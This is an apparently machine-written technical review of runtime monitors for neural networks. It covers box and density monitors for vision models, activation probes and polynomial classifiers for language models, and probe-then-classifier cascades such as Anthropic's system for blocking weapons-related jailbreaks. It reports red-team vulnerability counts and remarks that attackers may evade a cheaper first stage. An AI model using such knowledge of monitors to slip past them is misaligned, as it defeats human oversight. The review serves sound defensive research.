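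*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures how much space clustering removes from the original box. It divides that box into equal cells and counts the cells covered by the smaller boxes around the clusters. In one example, five points give a grid of 25 cells, and the boxes around two clusters cover seven of them, or 28%.

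Wu and colleagues also build separate boxes from training images that the network misclassified. If new activations fall only in a "correct" box, the monitor accepts the answer. If they fall in both kinds of box, it reports uncertainty, and if they fall in no "correct" box, it rejects the answer. The team tested 480 such monitors on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. False alarms were rare, but most monitors missed many bad inputs unless the clusters were very small. Clusters can also be too small, because a box around a single training example is pointless.

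Including misclassified training images in the ordinary boxes can make a monitor miss more errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, examined a network that got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. These images often had outlying activations that stretched the boxes a long way. Across 54 test scenarios, leaving out misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of warnings that were correct.

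Tiny variations in familiar scenes can also cause false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where the lighting changed slightly during the day. Cheng proposes recording the range of values each neuron could take under small changes to each training image, instead of a single value.

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, and a training image gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, so the neuron's value is 0.4. If a and b may each change by up to Δ = 0.05, the value can fall to 2 × 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25 or rise to 2 × 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.55. The monitor extends the neuron's range to include both limits. Engineers can compute such intervals layer by layer up to the tap. The same method works for on/off patterns, where a neuron may be either on or off if its interval includes both positive and negative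 values.

The resulting monitor provably never warns about an input if every value at the layer where the calculation starts is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training image. On the race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At 30 images per second, 0.125% means a false alarm every 27 seconds on average. The proof does not cover missed errors, and wider ranges leave more empty space inside the box. Some of Cheng's monitors produced no false alarms but hardly ever warned about anything.

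### Checking whether the layers agree

A monitor can estimate how densely the training activations fill each region instead of drawing a boundary. One way is to place a small bell-shaped curve on every training point and average the curves. In the two-neuron example, with curves of width 0.1, the estimated density at (0.45, 1.1) is about four times that in the empty corner, although both points lie inside the original box.

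SelfChecker, the system in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2021), estimates such densities for every category at every layer. For a new image, it finds the category with the highest density at each layer and compares it with the network's final answer. If the two differ in at least half of a selected group of layers, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm, which a further comparison can confirm or cancel. To select the layers, it tries different combinations on a labelled validation set and keeps the one that best identifies mistakes. Only this step requires examples of failure.

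*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, a later version by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, adds a second network that redraws a suspicious image to resemble the training data. The base network then classifies the redrawn image to suggest an alternative answer. The monitor flagged 63.10% of wrong answers and 5.77% of correct ones. For a network that is right 95% of the time, these rates would give about 316 justified warnings and 548 false alarms per 10,000 images.

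### Quantile markers

Boxes and densities require a separate record for each category, which works badly for object detectors because one image can contain many objects. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, summarise the whole image instead. They wanted to detect corrupted images as well as hardware faults, such as a memory error that flips one bit of a weight. Their method has five steps:

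1. In each monitored layer, add up the activations of every feature map, the grid that shows where in the image a particular feature appears. This gives one sum per feature map.
2. Sort the sums and read off the smallest, the largest and the nine values at 10% steps in between. These eleven values are the quantile markers.
3. Before deployment, record the lowest value m and the highest value M of each marker on fault-free training images.
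4. In operation, convert each marker q into an anomaly score between 0 and 1.
5. Pass the scores to a decision tree, a series of threshold questions that ends in a verdict.

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the anomaly score is

s = ½ (1 + tanh((q − M)/|M|)) if q ≥ m, and s = ½ (1 + tanh((m − q)/|m|)) if q < m.

Suppose a marker ranged from 2 to 10 on fault-free images. A value of 6 then scores 0.31, 20 scores 0.88, and 1 scores 0.73. A score above 0.5 means the marker is outside its normal range.

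The pattern of scores also helps to identify the cause. A flipped bit can make a few activations enormous, which mainly affects the highest marker in that layer. Noise in the image changes many activations slightly, so several markers move a little. Geissler and colleagues trained the tree to recognize these differences using failures they created by flipping bits, adding noise or blur to images, or changing the images' contrast. Recording the normal ranges requires no examples of failures.

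In their 2023 tests on five types of vision network, about 96% of the monitor's warnings were correct, and it caught about 98% of the faults that changed the network's output. Two to four markers from two or three layers kept at least 95% of this performance and added little computation for the larger networks. However, the test conditions favoured the monitor, because the faults were of the same kinds as in training and about two-thirds of the cases were faulty. Faults are much rarer in normal operation, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

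### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Like Ferreira and colleagues, Guérin and colleagues want to judge monitors by the errors they catch, not by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs. They also give this standard an exact definition. If f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer, the network's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

the set of all inputs that it gets right. Every other input is out of model scope. A perfect monitor would accept everything in D_f and reject everything else.

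Whether an input is out of distribution depends only on the training data, but whether it is out of model scope depends on the particular network.

Another objection to the older standard is that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that classifies small colour photographs. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the images in steps, with no obvious point at which the images became out of distribution.

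The team also used the true labels to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught. Objects from unknown categories are the easiest case for such a detector, because the network always misclassifies them. Even in this case, the detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. It missed more when the unfamiliar inputs were distorted or manipulated images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even training data usually contain a few misclassified images.

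Guérin and colleagues propose a new way to judge monitors that doesn't require changing the monitors themselves. Experiments are needed to determine how closely a box monitor's warnings match the network's scope.

### Two tests on runway images

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the limits the system was designed for. The second checks the brightness, saturation, edges and complexity of the image. The third uses boxes, built only from correct detections, around the activations of the last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues call the third an out-of-model-scope monitor because it reads values the network produces and they judge it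 by the network's errors.

The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images, and the network made a mistake on 20.2% of them. The table shows the published results converted to true and false positive rates.

| Monitor | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes on activations | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

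The first two monitors were barely better than chance at predicting errors, since flagging images at random would give equal rates in both columns. (The position monitor has another purpose, keeping the system within its intended limits.) The boxes did clearly better but still missed four errors out of five. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of usable answers is still too high for safety-critical systems.

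The box monitor did much worse on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The box monitor flagged only 6% of the wrong answers but 46% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the monitor along with the network it depends on. Another likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations belonging to each detected runway, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway. The image monitor rejected every image in this test, so it caught every error. Dario and colleagues recommend using it first to remove obviously unusual images, then using the box monitor on the rest.

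*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" in a different sense. Its monitor checks whether the network has found the features it needs, such as runway edges and markings. The monitor breaks the network's activations down into combinations of 512 recurring features and identifies which are present in an image. A linear classifier then adds positive weights for the useful features to a starting score low enough for rejection, so an image with none of them is rejected even if nothing about it looks unusual.

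Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the monitor on images that contained the runway and on crops from the same photographs that left out all four runway corners. Using 34 of the 512 features, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96. It can therefore detect when the runway corners are missing from an image, but the experiment did not test the harder task of detecting when the network has misplaced the corners of a visible runway.

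## Which layer to read, and how large the monitor becomes

The layer a monitor reads determines how many values it receives. A hidden layer can produce more values than the image contains, so reading one does not necessarily keep the monitor small. Pooling usually reduces its size more. For language models, even a fairly large probe needs very little arithmetic compared with the base network, but handling the activations can take noticeable time and memory.

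### From pixels to parameters

Suppose an image classifier takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. An early layer produces a 224 by 224 grid with 64 values at each position, and a later layer produces a 14 by 14 grid with 512 values at each position. The monitor is a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and a single output. Each hidden neuron has a weight for every input value plus a constant, and the output has 64 weights and a constant, so a monitor with n input values has 64n + 129 parameters. The table compares monitors that read every value with monitors that read only the average over all positions.

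| What the monitor reads | Values | Parameters | Values after averaging | Parameters after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw photograph | 150,528 | 9.6 million | 3 | 321 |
| Early layer | 3,211,264 | 205.5 million | 64 | 4,225 |
| Later layer | 100,352 | 6.4 million | 512 | 32,897 |

The early layer has 21 times as many values as the photograph, while the later layer has a third fewer than the photograph. Reading the later layer instead of the early one makes the monitor 32 times smaller. Averaging over the later layer's 196 positions makes the monitor another 195 times smaller.

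Averaging the raw photograph allows the smallest monitor, but it leaves only three values, the picture's average red, green and blue. Averaging works better on a hidden layer because each of the 512 values already measures how strongly some learned feature is present.

Averaging hides how concentrated a feature is, as well as where it is. A feature with an activation of 19.6 at one position and 0 everywhere else has an average of 0.1, the same as a feature with an activation of 0.1 across the whole image. A small but important object can therefore be indistinguishable from weak background activation. The average also doesn't show whether two features occurred in the same place or in opposite corners.

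Engineers can keep some of this information without returning to 6.4 million parameters. Averaging each quarter of the grid separately gives 2,048 values and a monitor with about 131,000 parameters. Alternatively, the 32,897-parameter monitor can score each of the 196 positions, as a probe on a language model scores each token. This keeps the location and adds no parameters, but it takes about 6.4 million multiplications per image instead of 33,000.

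Monitors that store boxes grow differently. Wu and colleagues point out that a box over n neurons needs 2n stored numbers, and that the time to check it grows in proportion to n. For a classifier with 1,000 categories and one box per category, the averaged later layer requires about 1 million stored numbers, and the full layer about 200 million. Checking an image requires only the box for the predicted category, which takes at most 1,024 comparisons with the averaged layer. Dividing each category into several clusters multiplies both the storage and the number of comparisons.

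### The arithmetic for a language model

A linear probe on a language model with 4,096 activations per token has 4,097 parameters, which take up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each. The probe uses the same weights for every token, so its size does not depend on the length of the text, though the amount of computation usually does. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) gives approximate formulas for this computation. In the table, H is the number of activations per token, L is the number of tokens, and P is the number of parameters in a separate text monitor. An operation is one addition or multiplication. The last column uses H = 5,120, L = 1,000 and P = 7 billion.

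| Monitor | Operations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2H | 10,240 |
| Probe on the mean | LH + 2H | 5.1 million |
| Rolling-window probe | 2LH + 2L | 10.2 million |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 20.5 million |
| Separate text monitor | 2PL | 14 trillion |

The mean probe adds up all the token vectors and then computes one weighted sum. The rolling-window probe computes a weighted sum for every token. The attention probe computes two per token, so it needs 2H + 1 parameters instead of H + 1. A text monitor does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token.

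By the same rule, a base model with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 trillion operations to process the 1,000 tokens. The text monitor adds 22% to this, and the attention probe adds about 0.00003%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes a similar estimate for a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It assumes 46 layers with 4,096 activations each per token, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. But the model's configuration, as a user quotes it on Hugging Face, lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, so the probe actually needs about 667,000 operations. The paper's conclusion still holds, because even the small Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion operations per token as a text monitor, or 12,000 times as many.

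### What the cheaper monitors give up

Guan and colleagues also compared four probes, all trained on one layer of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-32B, with two text monitors. They tested all six on 829 responses that the same model had given to jailbreak prompts; 346 of the responses were harmful. The mean probe had the highest AUROC of the four probes, 0.982, but Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.996.

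The difference was larger once the researchers fixed a threshold. They aimed for a 5% false positive rate but had only 51 safe responses for setting the threshold. The mean probe flagged 19.0% of the safe test responses and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%, although both caught about 97% to 99% of the harmful ones.

When the monitors had to judge responses as the model wrote them, the rolling-window probe was the best probe. It caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. Qwen3Guard also flagged responses earlier, typically after 3% of the response compared with 14% for the probe, but it needed about 760,000 times as many operations as the probe.

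In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with standalone classifiers of several sizes, which were smaller language models from the same family as the base model. They trained all the monitors on the roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts described earlier.

The team also tested a design between a probe and a separate model. They gave the monitor its own copy of the base model's final layer and retrained only that copy. The monitor and the base model shared the earlier layers, and the original final layer still produced the normal answer. The retrained copy read a question at the end of the prompt and predicted either "harmful" or "not".

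| Monitor | Cost as a share of the base model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the mean | 0.1% (illustrative) | worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) | about equal to the 25% classifier |
| Standalone classifiers | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% | used for comparison |

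Anthropic chose the three illustrative figures because the true ones depend on confidential details of the model. The 0.1% figure for a simple probe is probably far too high. With the earlier example's 5,120 activations per token and 32 billion parameters, scoring every token takes less than a millionth of the base model's computation. The figure for the retrained layer is harder to check because it depends on the number of layers and the length of the added question.

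The two probes that use the least compute differ only in how they combine the tokens. One did worse than the smallest standalone classifier, while the other beat a classifier that uses more than three times as much compute as the smallest. A single retrained layer did better than either probe, and retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers brought no clear further improvement. The single retrained layer made larger errors than fully trained classifiers on data similar to the training set, but did about as well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because it builds on a larger model.

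This comparison may favour the probes in one respect and the retrained layer in another. The attackers who supplied part of the test data were trying to get past other classifiers on other Claude models, so nobody had searched for weaknesses in these monitors. The standalone classifiers might also have improved with longer training. Anthropic later tested the monitors that need little compute as a first filter for one that needs more.

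### Whether a larger monitor detects more

A linear probe adds up the evidence from each activation separately, so it cannot represent a case where two activations matter only in combination. Suppose one activation measures how much a text concerns explosives and another measures how much it gives instructions. With equal weights, a linear probe gives the same score to texts with activations (1, 1) and (2, 0), although only the first contains instructions about explosives. The product of the two activations is 1 for the first text and 0 for the second, so a monitor that includes this product can tell them apart.

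Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to a linear probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier begins with the linear score and then adds terms for pairs of activations, triples, and so on up to groups of five. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per token, so separate weights for all the pairs would require about 29 million parameters, and for all the triples about 155 billion. The researchers avoid this with the formula

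s = w_0 + w·z + Σ_k Σ_r λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r)·z)^k,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each term first reduces the activations to a single number, u·z, and then raises it to a power. In the example with two activations, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) with the weights ¼ and −¼ give

¼(z_1 + z_2)² − ¼(z_1 − z_2)² = z_1 z_2,

which is the required product. The full classifier for Gemma has 5,377 parameters for the linear part and 64 × 5,377 for each of the four higher powers, or 1,381,889 altogether.

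Training begins with an ordinary linear probe and adds one power at a time, leaving the earlier terms fixed. The monitor can therefore stop after any term and still have a usable score. For example, it can stop once the estimated probability of harm is above 0.9 or below 0.1. On Gemma, stopping early in this way often gave about the same results as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters than a linear probe.

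Oldfield and colleagues tested the monitors on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many jailbreaks. They report F1 = 2QR / (Q + R), where R is the true positive rate and Q is the precision, the share of warnings that are correct. A monitor with 90% precision that catches 80% of harmful prompts has an F1 of about 85%. All the monitors in the table read the average activations of layer 40.

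| Monitor | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.9% |
| Pairs of activations only | 344,129 | 87.8% |
| Small neural network | 1,382,147 | 88.2% |
| Truncated polynomial | 1,381,889 | 88.5% |

The polynomial has 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe and improved F1 by 1.6 points. Its advantage was larger for some kinds of harm, reaching nearly 10 points of accuracy on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes. But a linear probe on layer 32 of the same model reached 88.0%, so moving the linear probe by eight layers helped almost as much as the extra parameters. On four base models, each read at the layer with the best validation results, the polynomial's advantage ranged from 0.04 to 1.35 points.

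For 1,000 tokens, the whole monitor uses about 50% more computation than a linear probe, not 257 times as much. Averaging the activations takes about 5.4 million additions, and the polynomial then needs about 2.8 million operations. A more serious concern than computation is overfitting when labels are scarce. The training set here had more than 80,000 examples, and the researchers expect smaller sets to need stronger safeguards against overfitting.

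Extra parameters may be more useful before pooling than after it. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compares three ways of combining activations from every token and layer of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. The first simply pools them and has about 3,000 parameters. The second learns a weight for each token and layer, using about 100,000 parameters. The third uses multi-head self-attention, which lets tokens exchange information before pooling, and has about 35 million parameters. All three monitors leave the base model frozen.

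| Method | Parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 3,000 | 82.8% | 73.5% |
| Learned weights | 100,000 | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 88.6% | 84.5% |

The ranking was the same on two other base models. It was also the same when monitors trained on WildGuardMix were tested on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts labeled for toxic content and jailbreaks, although all the scores fell. The largest monitor came close to WildGuard, a separate text monitor with 7 billion parameters that scores 88.9% on WildGuardMix.

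The first 100,000 parameters brought more than half of the improvement, and self-attention used 350 times as many parameters to get the rest. The gains are not due to size alone, because the three methods also differ in what they can select. The polynomial, for example, receives already averaged activations and cannot recover what the averaging removed.

### Which layers carry the evidence

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to read them all. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector for a linear probe. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

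Meyoyan and Del Corro's results suggest that this is because a probe on any single layer would miss part of the evidence. Their second method learns a weight for each layer, which shows how much it relies on that layer. For toxic prompts that it classified correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28 of the model's 28 layers. For harmless prompts, most of the weight was on the last two.

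However, including every layer does not help if the monitor averages them. Meyoyan and Del Corro's simple pooling of all layers scored 82.8% on WildGuardMix. On a closely related version of the same model, Oldfield and colleagues got 84.6% with a linear probe on layer 12 alone. The probe on Claude has a separate weight for every activation in every layer, so it can give almost no weight to layers that add only noise.

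The best single layer varies between models and tasks. Kramár and colleagues followed convention and read Gemini's middle layer, but in Anthropic's early experiments in 2025, linear probes worked well right up to the final layer. Oldfield and colleagues tried several of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers. The table shows the F1 of linear probes on the validation set, which engineers would use to choose the layer, and on the test set.

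| Layer | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 96.0% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Test | 85.2% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 83.9% |

Layer 12 does best on the validation set and layer 10 does best on the test set, but choosing the wrong one lowers the score by only 0.4 points. A much bigger problem is that scores drop by more than ten points from validation to test. The test prompts evidently differ from the training data in ways that matter more than the exact choice of layer.

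The early layers of a vision network often produce much more data than the later ones, which complicates monitoring. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) studies monitors for two networks that locate objects in three dimensions. Previous monitors for ordinary images mostly read the last layer of the network's feature extractor. For 3D detection, reading earlier layers made the network's errors easier to recognise but required more computation. The paper also presents a monitor that combines several layers and is designed to run fast enough for use in a vehicle.

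This fits the earlier example of the driving network whose late layers had lost almost all information about vehicles in adjacent lanes. Testing several layers is therefore safer than relying on a convention. Wu and colleagues did this by building separate box monitors for each of the last four layers of a digit classifier.

For a linear probe on a language model, reading all the layers seems a sensible default if the software gives access to them. In a model with 62 layers of 5,376 activations each, this probe needs about 333,000 parameters, compared with 5,377 for a single-layer probe, but it is still a small monitor. It must wait for the final layer, whereas a probe on a middle layer can finish while the base network is still computing.

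### Measured time and memory

Operation counts leave out the work of moving activations and starting many small calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). Meyoyan and Del Corro measured actual time and memory use with 2,000 prompts of up to 512 tokens. The base model processed one prompt at a time and produced one output token for each. For comparison, they ran three separate text monitors before the base model.

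| Configuration | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With learned weights | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With ToxicChat-T5 (780 million parameters) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| With WildGuard (7 billion) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| With Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

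Even the simplest probe added 12% to the processing time, although pooling all the layers takes less than 0.002% of the base model's operations. The self-attention monitor added 52%. These percentages would be much lower for a typical chatbot answer, since 3 extra milliseconds while the model reads the prompt is a tiny part of an answer that takes several seconds. But a vision network in a car may have only a few tens of milliseconds for each image, so its engineers need to measure the delay instead of estimating it from the number of operations. The test is also little guide to the delay on a busy server, where the monitor and the base network may compete for the same hardware.

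The two kinds of monitor need extra memory for different reasons. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 GB at two bytes each, nearly all of the increase. The learned-wethe monitor's parameters take up less than half a megabyte, but it raised peak memory by about 250 MB. Most of this was probably activations and intermediate results. A network can normally discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a monitor that combines several layers may need to keep them longer.

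An all-layer linear probe can run without storing every layer's activations. Its score is a sum with one term per layer, w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + …, so the monitor can add each term as soon as that layer is finished and keep only the running total. Self-attention can't be computed this way because it compares tokens with one another.

### Saving activations or computing them again

Storing activations for training and later analysis can take far more space than the monitor itself. At two bytes per value, one layer with 5,120 activations produces about 10 kilobytes per token, while the token's text is typically a few bytes. Guan and colleagues trained their probes on 20,000 examples. A mean probe needs only one mean vector per example, and saving these would take about 200 MB. If each example had 442 tokens, the average length in their cost estimates, saving every token's activations would take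 about 90 GB for one layer and more than 5 TB for 60 such layers.

Saved activations can also reveal what users wrote, so deleting the prompts is not enough to protect privacy if the activations remain. Meyoyan and Del Corro recommend treating activations as sensitive data, with restricted access and limited storage time.

Engineers who have not saved the activations can obtain them by replay, running the recorded text through the base model again. They might do this to check old conversations with a new probe. Replay requires another forward pass, so the monitor's extra compute is no longer negligible. If the base model is larger than a suitable text monitor, the probe uses more compute than the text monitor would.

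Guan and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their probes on conversations from smaller models. The probes only worked with activations from Qwen2.5-32B, so the researchers had to run each finished conversation through that model. For a 442-token conversation, their formula gives about 28 trillion operations, eight times as many as Qwen3Guard needed for one of similar length.

Detection was also worse. On responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the mean probe's AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.982 on Qwen2.5-32B's own responses. The rolling-window probe reached 0.962 and Qwen3Guard 0.978. The unfamiliar source of the text probably lowered the scores more than replay did. A model that rereads its own earlier conversation under the same conditions should produce nearly the same activations, so the probe should work about as well as it did the first time.

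## Using a small monitor to decide when to run a larger one

A probe takes almost no compute to run, while a larger, separate text monitor often makes fewer mistakes. Engineers can combine the two in a cascade, where the probe scores every input and only inputs with inconclusive scores go to the text monitor. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector by Paul Viola and Michael Jones, in which a first step that took little compute rejected most candidates and left only the unclear ones for more compute-intensive steps.

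### What a cascade costs

Let C₁ be the cost of running the probe on an input, C₂ the cost of running the larger monitor, and f the fraction of inputs that go to the larger monitor. The average cost per input is then

C₁ + f·C₂.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of low-compute classifiers, a probe uses an illustrative 0.1% of the base model's compute, and the largest of the smaller standalone classifiers uses 25%. If 5% of inputs go to that classifier, the cascade uses 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35% of the base model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues count only harmless inputs in f, the fraction sent to the larger classifier, because harmful ones are too rare in real traffic to affect the total much.

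| First stage | C₁ | Share sent on | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (larger monitor on everything) | – | 100% | 25% | – |
| Probe | 0.1% | 5% | 1.35% | 18.5 times |
| Probe | 0.1% | 20% | 5.1% | 4.9 times |
| Text monitor a third as costly as the larger one | 8.3% | 5% | 9.6% | 2.6 times |

When the first stage is a probe, total compute depends almost entirely on how many inputs the probe passes to the larger monitor. A small text monitor used as the first stage can cut compute by at most a factor of three, because it has to run on every input.

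The formula gives an average, but a doubtful input takes C₁ + C₂, and the answer may have to wait for both monitors. For a chatbot, this delay affects only a small share of requests. But in a car, fog could make every camera image doubtful for several minutes, so the hardware would need enough capacity to run the larger monitor on every image.

A cascade makes false alarms from the probe much less harmful, since they lead only to a second check. If the probe sends 5% of harmless inputs to the larger monitor, and that monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the cascade refuses 0.05% of harmless inputs. A probe alone would need a much stricter threshold to reach that rate, and would miss more attacks.

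However, the larger monitor cannot catch attacks that the probe misses, because it never receives them. If the probe sends on 95% of attacks and the larger monitor catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect larger monitor would raise this only to 95%.

### One threshold or two

In the simplest cascade, the probe has one threshold. Inputs that score below it count as harmless, and the larger monitor classifies the rest. The larger monitor can therefore clear inputs that the probe flagged, but it cannot flag inputs that the probe passed.

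A cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, accepts inputs that the small monitor scores below τ₁, flags those it scores above τ₂, and sends only the rest to the larger monitor. Cunningham and colleagues tested a one-threshold cascade in 2025 and suggested two thresholds as a possible improvement. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for Gemini.

The following example has eight prompts, sorted by probe score. The larger monitor makes two mistakes, on A and G.

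| Prompt | Probe score | Correct label | Larger monitor's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | harmless | harmful |
| B | −4 | harmless | harmless |
| C | −1 | harmful | harmful |
| D | 0 | harmless | harmless |
| E | 1 | harmless | harmless |
| F | 2 | harmful | harmful |
| G | 4 | harmful | harmless |
| H | 5 | harmful | harmful |

| Arrangement | Prompts sent to the larger monitor | Mistakes |
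|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 2 (C and E) |
| Larger monitor alone | 8 | 2 (A and G) |
| One threshold, −2 | 6 | 1 (G) |
| Two thresholds, −2 and 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

In this example, the cascade does better than either monitor alone because the two make different mistakes and the probe is wrong only when its score is close to the middle. If engineers raised the lower threshold to −0.5, the cascade would wrongly accept C without running the larger monitor. Real probes can also be wrong when their scores are far from the middle.

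The upper threshold is also risky, because a harmless prompt that scores 2 would trigger a warning without a second check. It saves less computation on real traffic than in this example, since few real inputs are harmful enough to score that high.

To choose the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every labelled prompt to the larger monitor, then calculate how the error changes as the probe takes over prompts from either end of the list. In the example, letting the probe handle A removes a mistake, B changes nothing, and C adds a mistake. From the other end, H changes nothing, G removes a mistake, F changes nothing, and E adds a mistake. The two ends do not affect each other, so the method can always continue from whichever end offers the better trade-off between error and use of the larger monitor.

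Engineers can also choose at random between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt. If one pair sends 2% of prompts to the larger monitor and the other sends 8%, using each pair half the time sends 5% on average. The expected error is halfway between the errors of the two pairs.

### A tenfold saving in Anthropic's first tests

In their 2025 tests, Cunningham and colleagues used a second-stage classifier as large as the base model, so C₂ was 100%. The best first stages were the probe with a moving average and the single retrained layer described earlier. Either one reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection.

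When the team limited total compute to less than 5% of the full-size classifier's, the probe was the best first stage. The retrained layer uses 4.25%, so by the formula, a 5% limit would leave enough compute to send only 0.75% of harmless inputs to the full-size classifier. With the probe, the same limit would leave enough for 4.9%.

Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the first stage removed many inputs that the full-size classifier would have flagged by mistake, but few real attacks. They warn that this advantage on a fixed test set could disappear if attackers find the first stage easier to evade. When the threshold was so high that few inputs reached the second stage, the cascade could do worse than its first stage alone.

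### The production system for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) built a cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in several steps. Anthropic's previous system had one text monitor for prompts and another for answers. The team first replaced both with an exchange classifier, a text monitor that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was harder to evade but used 50% more compute. They then put a smaller text monitor in front of a newer exchange classifier, and finally replaced the smaller monitor with a linear probe.

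In the final system, the probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text monitor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two raw scores:

s = 0.55 · s_probe + 0.45 · s_text.

The text monitor's score therefore does not simply override the probe's. If the text monitor's score is −2, the combined score is 0.75 when the probe's score is 3 and −0.35 when the probe's score is 1. With a final threshold of 0, the system would refuse the first exchange and allow the second.

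Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live requests without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text monitor, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to attack its own system, also tested each version by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

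| System | Compute, compared with previous system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text monitors | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text monitor | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Part of this saving comes from the newer text monitor, which uses a third of the compute of the old one, rather than from the cascade. In the cascade of two text monitors, the first stage used about 77% of the compute, and only about 10% of traffic went on to the second. Replacing that first stage with a probe cut the system's compute to about an eighth.

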